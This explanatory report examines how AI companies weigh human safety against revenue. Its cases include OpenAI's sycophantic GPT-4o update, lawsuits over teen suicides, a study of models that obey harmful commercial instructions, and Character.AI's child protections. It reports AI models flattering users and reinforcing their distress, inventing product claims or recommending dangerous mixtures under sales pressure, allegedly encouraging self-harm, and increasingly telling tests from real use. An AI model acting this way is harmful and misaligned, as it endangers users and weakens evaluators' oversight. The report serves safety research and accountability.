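# Putting human safety first in AI development: the difficulties companies face

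## What it means to put human safety first, and where in development it is decided

Putting human safety first means that an artificial intelligence (AI) company protects people from its systems even if it loses customers, time or money as a result. Most large developers say they aim to do this. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more have joined since, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Such commitments remain largely voluntary, although California and the European Union have begun to make parts of them legally binding. Almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI for work and learning, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent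 experts.

Safeguarding here means protecting three groups of people from harm by an AI system. Users are the people who talk to a chatbot or ride in a driverless car. Third parties are people who never chose to use the system but are affected by its use, such as a woman whose photograph a stranger alters or a pedestrian at a crossing. The public at large is everyone exposed to a danger whose victims cannot be identified in advance, such as a model that helps somebody make a biological weapon.

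These groups differ in what they can do for themselves. Users who are harmed can complain or cancel, but they may also enjoy the feature that harms them. "Companion" apps, chatbots that play a friend or partner, have tens of millions of users, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a small share of these users show increased loneliness and reduced social engagement. Third parties have no account to cancel, and the public may not know a danger exists.

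Companies' written safety policies mostly address risks to the public at large. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), published in November 2025, found that these policies focus mainly on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously. A company could follow such a policy fully and still sell a product that harms an individual user, such as a lonely teenager.

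### A condition, or one aim among several

Giving safety strict priority means that no other aim counts until the system meets a safety requirement. If a company instead weighs safety against its other aims, enough revenue or speed can still outweigh safety, even if the company gives safety a heavy weight.

Suppose a model is due for release on Monday. On the Thursday before, a test of whether the model could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen gives an ambiguous result. A further test would settle the question, but it would take three weeks.

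A company that weighs its aims will try to put a number on each side. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, give a formula for the harm side. For each route of attack,

expected harm per year = *N* × *P* × *h*,

where *N* is the number of attempts, *P* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* the harm from each success. The harm that AI adds is this figure with AI minus the figure without it, summed over all the routes. Say, with invented numbers, that the team sees a 5% chance that the model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would add $200 million of expected harm over the three weeks. Releasing on Monday then carries an expected harm of $10 million. If the delay would cost $30 million in sales, the company releases. Had the team put the chance at 20%, the harm would come to $40 million and the company would wait.

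Under strict priority, the company does not consider the $30 million. The condition was that tests show the model is below the danger line, and they have not shown this, so the company waits.

There is a case for weighing risk against benefit, because no test brings risk down to zero. A company that required certainty would never release anything, and delay also withholds whatever good the model would do. But the numbers are much less certain than they look. Anterola and colleagues do not offer their formula as a rule for release decisions, and they found too little evidence to support any figure for biological risk, which is the subject of the Monday test. The 5% is therefore a guess made by people with a deadline. The company can also estimate its own $30 million fairly well, while the harm would fall mostly on others. This imbalance is a good reason to want a rule that lost sales cannot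 override.

Even a company that puts safety strictly first must still interpret the condition for proceeding. In passages that METR reproduces, OpenAI promises in its policy not to deploy a model with certain dangerous abilities until the risks are "sufficiently minimized", and the European Union's code of practice lets signatories proceed only if they determine the risks to be "acceptable". A company under pressure can lower its standard for either term without changing the text.

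Ambiguous results also occur in practice. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models might help novices make biological or chemical weapons, so they released the models with additional safeguards. In November 2026 METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) dealt with another unclear case. METR agreed with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, so the two could agree about the danger and still disagree about whether a rule had come into force.

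An outsider can tell whether a company puts people or revenue first only when the safe choice is not also the profitable one, because otherwise both kinds of company would act the same way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies to AI the idea of a costly signal, which is a statement or action that would harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it backed down. A public promise to test models is one example. CSET's definition concerns what a company loses by breaking a promise, whereas the cases below mostly concern what it loses by keeping one. Both matter, since a promise is unlikely to last if keeping it harms the company a lot and breaking it does little harm.

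Putting safety first often takes time. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, a study of what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) observe that people in organisations often see safety work as adding cost and delaying projects. Even a short delay can matter a good deal in AI. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

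### The stages at which the choice arises

The first choices concern training data. Developers can filter harmful material, including dangerous knowledge, out of the text and images a model learns from. This takes labour before there is a product.

The training goal is the next point at which safety is decided. After a first, general round of training, developers refine the model, partly through reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a person or an automatic check scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If the score depends on users' approval, training will favour answers that please users, including some that are against their interests. The people who choose how answers are scored may not think of it as a safety decision.

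Testing runs alongside training and continues after it. Microsoft's policy, for instance, calls for checks during the first round of training, at its end and again before deployment. The work is laborious because a model's refusals can mask an ability that a determined attacker could draw out. OpenAI's policy therefore prescribes tests on versions that almost never refuse, and treats even those results as a lower bound on the model's abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that tests before deployment do not reliably predict risk in real use, and that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. So the ambiguous result on the Thursday may become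 more common, and another three weeks of testing may not always resolve it.

Internal deployment means that a company uses a model itself before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues observe in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) that developers increasingly use very capable models in this way to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) had described governance of the practice as apparently absent. Companies are tempted to deploy internally because a stronger model can speed up their own research at once, and there are no customers who might complain. Some rules now cover this stage. California's law SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's emergency office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they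 specify another reasonable schedule. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei wants the law to go further and require a risk assessment before a company trains a new frontier model or deploys it internally.

Release is the stage that outsiders see, and a company has several options. It can admit a few trusted customers, open the model to everybody through an interface that it controls, or publish the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download. Anterola and colleagues represent the difference in harm with a multiplier, which is 1 for public access, below 1 for restricted access, and can be above 1 for open weights, since anyone can then copy the model and strip out its safeguards. A company can also hold the model back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite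 meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

After release, developers monitor how people use the system and update it. Monitoring may reveal a harm that testing missed. By then people rely on the product, and fixing the harm may mean removing something they like. If the company has published the model's weights, it cannot recall them.

When a company puts off a choice at one stage, it often has to make that choice later, when changes are harder. For example, changing the training goal before training starts may take only a debate in a meeting, while changing it after release can mean retraining the model and dealing with angry customers.

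### The tools companies use

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards, such as when a model can give novices meaningful help towards a known biological threat. Of the twelve frameworks METR compared in December 2025, nine had such thresholds and nine set conditions for halting deployment. Eight set conditions for halting development, which is the core of a "pause commitment".

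The thresholds are hard to compare. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks depends on how much additional harm is expected, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, so a model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Anterola and colleagues say that companies often rely on their own private tests, so outsiders have difficulty verifying that a model has crossed a threshold. Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's since September 2023.

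Other tools produce or present the evidence. Red-teaming is testing a system by trying to make it cause harm. Kroll and colleagues describe it as a probe for known failure modes, which can miss failures that nobody thought to test for. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead. A system card is a developer's report of a model's safety tests and their results, usually published at release.

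Safety committees and individual employees can also object. A safety committee reviews the evidence inside the company. For example, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models (accounts of how severe harm could come about) behind the company's thresholds. Such a committee's influence depends heavily on whether it decides or only advises. A protected channel for objections lets employees report a breach without fear for their jobs. In version 2.2 of its framework, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to reach the officer in charge of the policy, and ruled out contract terms that would stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

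An outside evaluator tests the model, or the company's claims about it, with varying degrees of independence. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days, worked unpaid, and let Anthropic review and edit the summary that went into the system card. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI was speeding up the company's own research, Anthropic gave METR far more access, including interviews with its researchers, but then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster.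 He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside the company with access like an employee's.

### The questions put to each case

None of these tools settles anything by itself. Kroll and colleagues argue that safety belongs to the whole organisation, including its incentives and its habits of communication, and that sound parts can still add up to an unsafe whole. They also reject the idea that disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger were freak accidents. Some people knew of the hazard beforehand, and the organisation did not act on it, partly through what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a breach because no disaster has yet followed. Each case below therefore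 answers five questions, which concern people and decisions as much as technology:

1. Who was to be protected: users, third parties or the public at large?
2. What would protection have cost, and who would have paid?
3. Who had the authority to decide, and who could only advise or object?
4. What did those people know at the time, as opposed to what came out later?
5. What did they do, and what changed afterwards?

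The nine cases run from 2018 to December 2026, and each shows a different obstacle. In one, users like the behaviour that harms them. In another, a government customer objects to the safeguards.

Selected cases cannot show how common a failure is. Reporters, courts and regulators investigate things that have gone wrong, whereas a release that a company quietly delayed for two weeks leaves little trace. A failure that a company concealed also leaves little trace, so the cases could make failures look either more or less common than they are. Only surveys and comparisons across many companies, which follow the cases, can provide much evidence of frequency.

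## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: user approval against user wellbeing

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered users. A model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests is usually called sycophancy. OpenAI had to protect its own users, even though those who tried the new version before launch had liked it.

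OpenAI explained what happened in a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a much fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The programmer Simon Willison had called the first post "relatively thin". Willison (2025), in a blog note also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compared the second to a good report on a service outage. Most of what outsiders know about the decision comes from OpenAI's two posts. In them, OpenAI is frank about the mistake but does not name the people who made the decision or discuss whether a deadline or a rival influenced them.

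### What OpenAI added to training

OpenAI updates the models in ChatGPT by repeating the later stages of training. It first trains a base model on examples of ideal replies, then uses reinforcement learning, which scores each reply by combining several "reward signals". These include whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The relative weights of the signals shape how the finished model behaves.

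The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory increases it broadly.

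### How a reward can turn towards flattery

Suppose a user shows ChatGPT a weak business plan, and training compares two replies. One calls the plan brilliant. The other points out that the costs exceed the income. With invented scores between 0 and 1, the flattering reply gets 0.4 for quality and 0.9 for user approval, while the candid reply gets 0.7 and 0.5. The total reward is

reward = (weight on quality × quality) + (weight on approval × approval).

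With weights of 0.9 on quality and 0.1 on approval, the candid reply scores 0.68 and the flattering reply 0.45. With equal weights, the flattering reply leads by 0.65 to 0.60. Once approval carries more than three sevenths of the total weight, or about 43%, training makes flattery more likely rather than candour, although neither reply has changed and nobody has told the model to flatter.

The example also shows how changes that look harmless one at a time can do damage together. Suppose quality has a weight of 1, and two teams each propose a new signal that happens to track approval, with a weight of 0.4. If the company adds only one of them, the candid reply still scores higher, 0.90 to 0.76, so each team's own test would have looked fine. If it adds both, the flattering reply scores higher, 1.12 to 1.10. This is only a sketch of the mechanism, because OpenAI has not published its real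 weights and some of its changes were not reward signals.

Approval differs from quality partly because users rate a reply soon after reading it, and may learn only weeks later whether the advice was any good. OpenAI said in its first post that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That should help with advice that users come to regret, but it helps less when a user becomes dependent on the chatbot, since that user may stay satisfied for a long time.

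### Why the launch went ahead

Before release, OpenAI ran the new version on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of everyone else. These users seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The new reward signal was based on much the same kind of evidence, so the test was likely to favour whatever the model had learned from that signal.

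The OpenAI safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also checked answers to high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide and health. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while" and its researchers were studying emotional reliance.

The only warning came from expert testers, experienced OpenAI staff who talk to each new model before launch to catch problems that automatic tests and A/B tests might miss. OpenAI calls these sessions "vibe checks". Some testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI considered whether to hold the update back on these impressions alone, but launched it because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

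OpenAI had some reason to release the update, given what it knew at the time. The testers' unease was vague, and a company that stopped for every vague doubt would hold back many harmless updates. But a short delay would probably have done OpenAI little harm. It expected the update to be so subtle that it did not plan an announcement, and a few more days would have let it ask the testers what felt off. It was also odd to overrule the testers because of an A/B test when their job was to notice problems that such a test could not detect.

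Strictly putting safety first would not have stopped this launch, because OpenAI had no release condition about sycophancy. Testers could give advice, but their doubts were not grounds for blocking a release.

### Four days, and new release rules

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. The model was flattering people and also validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could act this fast because it ran the model on its own servers and still had the old version.

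In the second post, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only indirect measurements or testers' impressions and A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. The commitment on testers' impressions matters most because it reverses the reasoning behind the April launch. Its effect depends on OpenAI's managers, who still decide how much unease among testers is enough to block a launch.

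The rollback returned users to an earlier GPT-4o but did not remove sycophancy from ChatGPT. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critical commentary, pointed to press accounts of people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. The commentator thought the problem had begun before the update and that the update had made it much worse, and wanted to know how often it happened.

### How many users show signs of distress

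OpenAI gave a partial answer six months later in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated the share of users who show signs of three kinds of trouble in a given week. The user counts below assume 800 million weekly users, since TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) reported more than that.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
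|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Adding the rows together would overstate the total, because some people show more than one sign.

To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and used a detection system to find matching conversations. Because these conversations are so rare, even a low rate of false positives can distort the estimates. For example, if 1,000 of a million users were in real trouble, a detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged only one in a thousand of the rest would flag 900 users in trouble and 999 who were fine. The estimate would be 0.19%, when the true rate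 was 0.10%. These error rates are hypothetical, and OpenAI published none with its estimates. It did acknowledge that its system produces false positives and that the figures may change materially as its methods improve.

Nobody can tell from the estimates whether ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, either. Many people with suicidal thoughts would have them anyway, and some may turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell. OpenAI also did not publish matching figures for April 2025, so nobody can calculate from these numbers how much harm the update did. The estimates do show how many people could be affected if a model handles such conversations badly. If a fault affected one in a hundred of the users with signs of suicidal planning, that would be 12,000 people in a week.

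OpenAI also reported improvement. Clinicians compared replies from GPT-4o and an updated version of its successor, GPT-5, in difficult conversations. They found that the updated GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesirable replies about self-harm and suicide, 42% fewer about emotional reliance and 39% fewer in other mental-health conversations. OpenAI chose these conversations because models were likely to fail in them, so the results do not describe ordinary use. The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had answered at random.

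At the same time, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. This partly fulfilled its promise from the previous May to test for more than malicious use.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. It was the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in them. *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025) reports that their lawyers say they will prove OpenAI rushed the chatbot to market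 for profit. A later section covers the shortening of OpenAI's safety tests.

Adam died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the sycophantic update, so the update cannot have contributed to his death. His family's complaint is about the earlier version of GPT-4o. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that they accuse OpenAI of releasing the model despite concerns about flattery and safety. Their lawyer also alleges that OpenAI twice changed its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, to require ChatGPT to engage in discussions of self-harm, according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. If the lawyer can prove this, the behaviour came from a deliberate policy, which would be more serious than a badly weighted reward.

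OpenAI denies responsibility. In its November 2025 answer to the family's lawsuit, quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA*, it attributed any harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT and pointed out that its terms forbid asking for advice about self-harm. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). OpenAI accuses the family of quoting the chats selectively and has given the court full transcripts under seal.

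Both sides could be right about the messages they cite. A chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still, in other messages, discourage a boy from talking to his parents. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can break down in long conversations and its filters sometimes underestimate how serious a message is. This acknowledgment weakens the argument from misuse, because a company that knows about these failures can foresee that some distressed users will have long conversations. But it does not show what caused this death, and the court will need the sealed transcripts to determine that.

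The case is now part of a larger proceeding. In February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate twelve suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was in place (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). His order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists the Raines' suit. By 1 December 2026 the proceeding had grown to 33 suits (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

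A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families can rely on strict liability, which requires them to show that a defect caused the harm but not that OpenAI was careless. They argue that putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety was such a defect. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service, which would mean the families have to prove carelessness.

In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims of safety, but they also cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. OpenAI's post-mortems describe the flattery of April 2025 as an accident, and the quick withdrawal of the update fits that account. The attorneys general can reply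 that OpenAI chose to reward user approval. Internal documents about why it did so would be better evidence than either argument.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested. Some preferred the older model's style, while others wrote about it as a lost friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, again over the objections of users attached to it.

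The protests show that removing a risky feature can be a real loss for users. If OpenAI's estimate is roughly right, more than 99% of weekly users show no sign of heightened attachment, so a company that withdraws a warm and agreeable model takes it away from many people who used it without trouble. But the protests do not establish that the model was good for those who missed it most, because people would object to losing something they had come to depend on as well as something that helped them.

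This is difficult for a company because its usual evidence of what customers want doesn't show whether they are being harmed. The clinicians who compared the models found that GPT-4o gave more undesirable replies than the later GPT-5 in conversations about emotional reliance, which is some reason to think the protesters were asking for the less safe model.

As a compromise, by October 2025 OpenAI was switching sensitive conversations to safer models, even when the user had chosen a different one. This limits the user's choice only where OpenAI thinks the danger is greatest, but it relies on the same difficult task of detecting distress. After the Raines sued, OpenAI also introduced parental controls and began work on age checks, which are covered with the cases about children in the next section.

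### When a business's instructions conflict with the user's interests

Many people use AI models through other companies, such as a shop that builds its sales assistant on a developer's model. The shop writes the system prompt and may want something that is bad for the customer. In *The Missing Red Line*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested whether models protect users in that situation.

Petrova and Burden wrote 32 scenarios about healthcare, finance, law, travel and shopping. In each, the tested model had a list of products with their profit margins, and the more profitable products could do the user more harm. They ran every scenario with five levels of commercial pressure, for 160 combinations. The lowest level had no sales goal. At the highest, the instructions made revenue "the only metric" and required the model to leave out warnings that might put a buyer off. One AI model, Claude Sonnet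 4.5, played the user, and another, Claude Opus 4.5, scored the conversations from 1 (the tested model protected the user) to 10 (it complied fully with harmful instructions). Petrova and Burden counted scores of 7 or more as catastrophic failures.

The table gives the failure rates under the highest pressure. Its last column shows how closely harmful behaviour rose with the seriousness of the possible harm, from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one).

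| Model | Developer | Catastrophic failures | Correlation with severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 0% | −0.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 2% | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 17% | 0.19 |
| Mistral Large | Mistral | 26% | 0.48 |
| Qwen 3 235B | Alibaba | 27% | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 29% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 32% | 0.06 |
| Grok 4.1 | xAI | 41% | 0.29 |

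In one conversation, a user on blood thinners asked whether a supplement was safe, and Grok 4.1 falsely replied that it had no known interactions. In another, Gemini 3 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a mixture of cleaning chemicals could be lethal, and then recommended it. The most common failure was making up claims, such as that a product was "doctor recommended."

The study's title refers to the last column. Ideally, the numbers there would be strongly negative, meaning that models became more careful as the danger grew. None of the eight models showed a significant fall in harmful behaviour, and five showed a significant rise. But Petrova and Burden compared different scenarios, and healthcare had the highest average level of harmful compliance, so the pattern may partly reflect weak training on medical subjects. Raising the stakes within a single scenario would be a better test of whether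 models take severity into account.

There are other reasons for caution. The user was an AI model built to probe for failures, and the conversations were all in English, so the rates do not predict how often real customers receive such advice. The levels of pressure were not always distinct. The conversation about cleaning chemicals is labelled "moderate", yet its instructions made revenue the model's "sole objective". Petrova and Burden also report that the highest pressure raised average harmful compliance by 504%, from a baseline of 1.08. Taken literally, that gives an average of about 6.5 out of 10, which is hard to reconcile with two models that almost never failed and a 41% failure rate for the worst model.

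Claude Opus 4.5 was both the judge and the best-scoring model, so it may have favoured itself. Petrova and Burden checked this by having GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro score 450 conversations from related scenarios. Both gave Claude models an advantage similar to the one Claude gave them. Human scores on 100 conversations also agreed closely with the judge's. These checks make favouritism an unlikely explanation for the large gaps, though the difference between 0% and 2% is too small to mean much.

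The two low scores suggest that a developer can build a model that follows a shop's instructions and still refuses to endanger the shop's customers. Petrova and Burden think Anthropic probably trained for such conflicts, but they had no access to its training methods. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

The problem is also hard for a customer to notice. Someone using ChatGPT directly may at least sense that it is flattering them, but a shopper normally cannot see what the shop has told its assistant to do. Petrova and Burden therefore want transparency rules to cover the goals that businesses give their AI systems.

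## Companion chatbots and children: Character.AI and Meta

Character.AI is an app for talking to AI characters, most of them created by its users. People use it for entertainment, role play and companionship. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, founded the company behind it, Character Technologies, in November 2021. By March 2023, investors valued the company at more than a billion dollars, although it had no revenue, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

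When a GPT-4o update made ChatGPT too agreeable, OpenAI could withdraw the update and keep its product. Character.AI had less room for such a fix, because emotional attachment was much of what drew people to the app. Active users spent about 120 minutes a day on it, according to a sworn declaration by its chief executive, described in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026). The company also trained its models on users' conversations, as Futurism's *Did Google Test an Experimental AI on Kids, With Tragic Results?* reports, so long conversations not only held users' attention but also supplied training data.

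In late 2025, about 10% of Character.AI's roughly 20 million monthly users were under 18, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. The company's chief executive said the share used to be higher.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had talked extensively with Character.AI chatbots, and his mother, Megan Garcia, says his mental health deteriorated over ten months. In October 2024 she sued the company, its founders and Google, which had recently paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought the founders back. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026), Garcia alleged that Sewell felt he had fallen in love with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character, and that the company neither told her nor offered help when he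 expressed suicidal thoughts. Her lawyers also claimed that Character.AI and Google released an untested product they knew probably posed serious risks.

Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case on free speech grounds, arguing that a chatbot's words deserve the same First Amendment protection as other media. Courthouse News reported that the company cited earlier suits that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game Dungeons & Dragons.

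On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. Legal Newsline reported that she allowed claims against Google but dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output was speech "at this stage", which left the question open. The title of a summary by the law firm Akin, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), overstates her order. She also found that the company could assert its users' right to receive the chatbots' words, according to an account published by the Free Speech Center.

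The next stage would have been gathering evidence. MLex expected Garcia's lawyers to question executives about what they knew about the risks and when. In early 2026, however, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several families' suits, including Garcia's. A trial is therefore unlikely to reveal what the executives knew or to decide whether a chatbot's output is speech.

### From filters to a ban

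After Garcia sued, Character.AI added protections for teenagers one at a time. It filtered the characters they could find, limited romantic conversations, notified them of the time they had spent and gave parents a tool to follow their children's use. It also gave under-18s a separate version of its language model, designed to produce less sensitive or suggestive material, according to terms of use recorded by ConductAtlas (2026). Teenagers could still have open-ended chats with characters, which can go on indefinitely and in any direction.

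Karandeep Anand, who became chief executive in June 2025, said these measures had already lost the company much of its under-18 user base, according to BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*. He also wanted to relax some restrictions. That summer he told users that a "less overbearing" safety filter was one of his top priorities, and he gave CNN the example of a filter that might censor mentions of blood in vampire stories. He had a point, since blocking harmless fiction annoys people without protecting anyone.

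There is some evidence that the filters also let serious harm through. Kentucky's attorney general sued the company in January 2026, and a less redacted version of the complaint appeared that October. According to Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, this version contains 2025 conversations in which chatbots allegedly encouraged users, including children, to starve or injure themselves. No court has tested these allegations, and Oberoi could not reproduce the behaviour after the company added further safeguards.

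On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). It immediately limited teenagers to two hours a day and planned to reduce this to zero by 25 November. The company said it was responding to regulators, safety experts and parents. Anand later said that it "wasn't a very hard decision", according to Sherwood News.

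The Kentucky Attorney General pointed out that teenagers could still use other parts of the app, including a feature called Stories, so the ban was narrower than some headlines implied. It may also have taken longer than promised. The chief executive's declaration describes several months of restrictions, beginning in October 2025, before the company eliminated teenagers' access to open-ended chat.

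### Why the strongest measure came last

The ban came 20 months after Sewell's death and a year after his mother sued. By then it was fairly cheap. The company was reportedly on course for revenue of $50 million a year. If under-18s brought in revenue in proportion to their numbers, losing all of them would cost $5 million a year, or about $400,000 a month. This is a rough estimate, because teenagers may pay less than adults or use the app more. But even twice that amount would be only about a tenth of the $8 million to $9 million a month the company was losing in 2026.

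Revenue also grew after the ban. Advertising brought in about $0.5 million in July 2025 and $2.5 million in August 2026, when total revenue reached $5.3 million. Revenue might have grown faster if teenagers had still been chatting, but the company kept selling advertisements and subscriptions without them.

Banning teenagers would probably have hurt Character.AI more in 2023, when they made up a larger share of its audience and the company, which had no revenue, had little else to show investors. Keeping them later became riskier. By October 2025 several families had sued, federal regulators had demanded information, and senators had just proposed a law against companion chatbots for minors. A company that simply weighed safety against its other aims could have chosen the same moment for a ban. A company that gave safety strict priority would have closed open-ended chat to minors until it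 had good evidence that they could use it safely.

A kinder explanation is that many teenagers used the app without apparent harm, so it was reasonable to try milder measures first and go further when they proved inadequate. Anand has also left open the possibility of bringing back typed chat for teenagers if the technology improves. The public evidence fits both explanations, and only internal records could show how much the company knew while it was trying the milder measures.

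### The bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, blaming legal expenses and the high price of computing power and AI talent, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*. Its accounts suggest that protecting children did not ruin the company. It spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which took the figure from the news site 404 Media. That is $7 million a month, more than the company's total revenue in its best month. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reported that the company itself told the court its business was unsustainable even without its legal problems. Most of the legal costs also arose from alleged harm to users, some of which earlier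 protection might have prevented.

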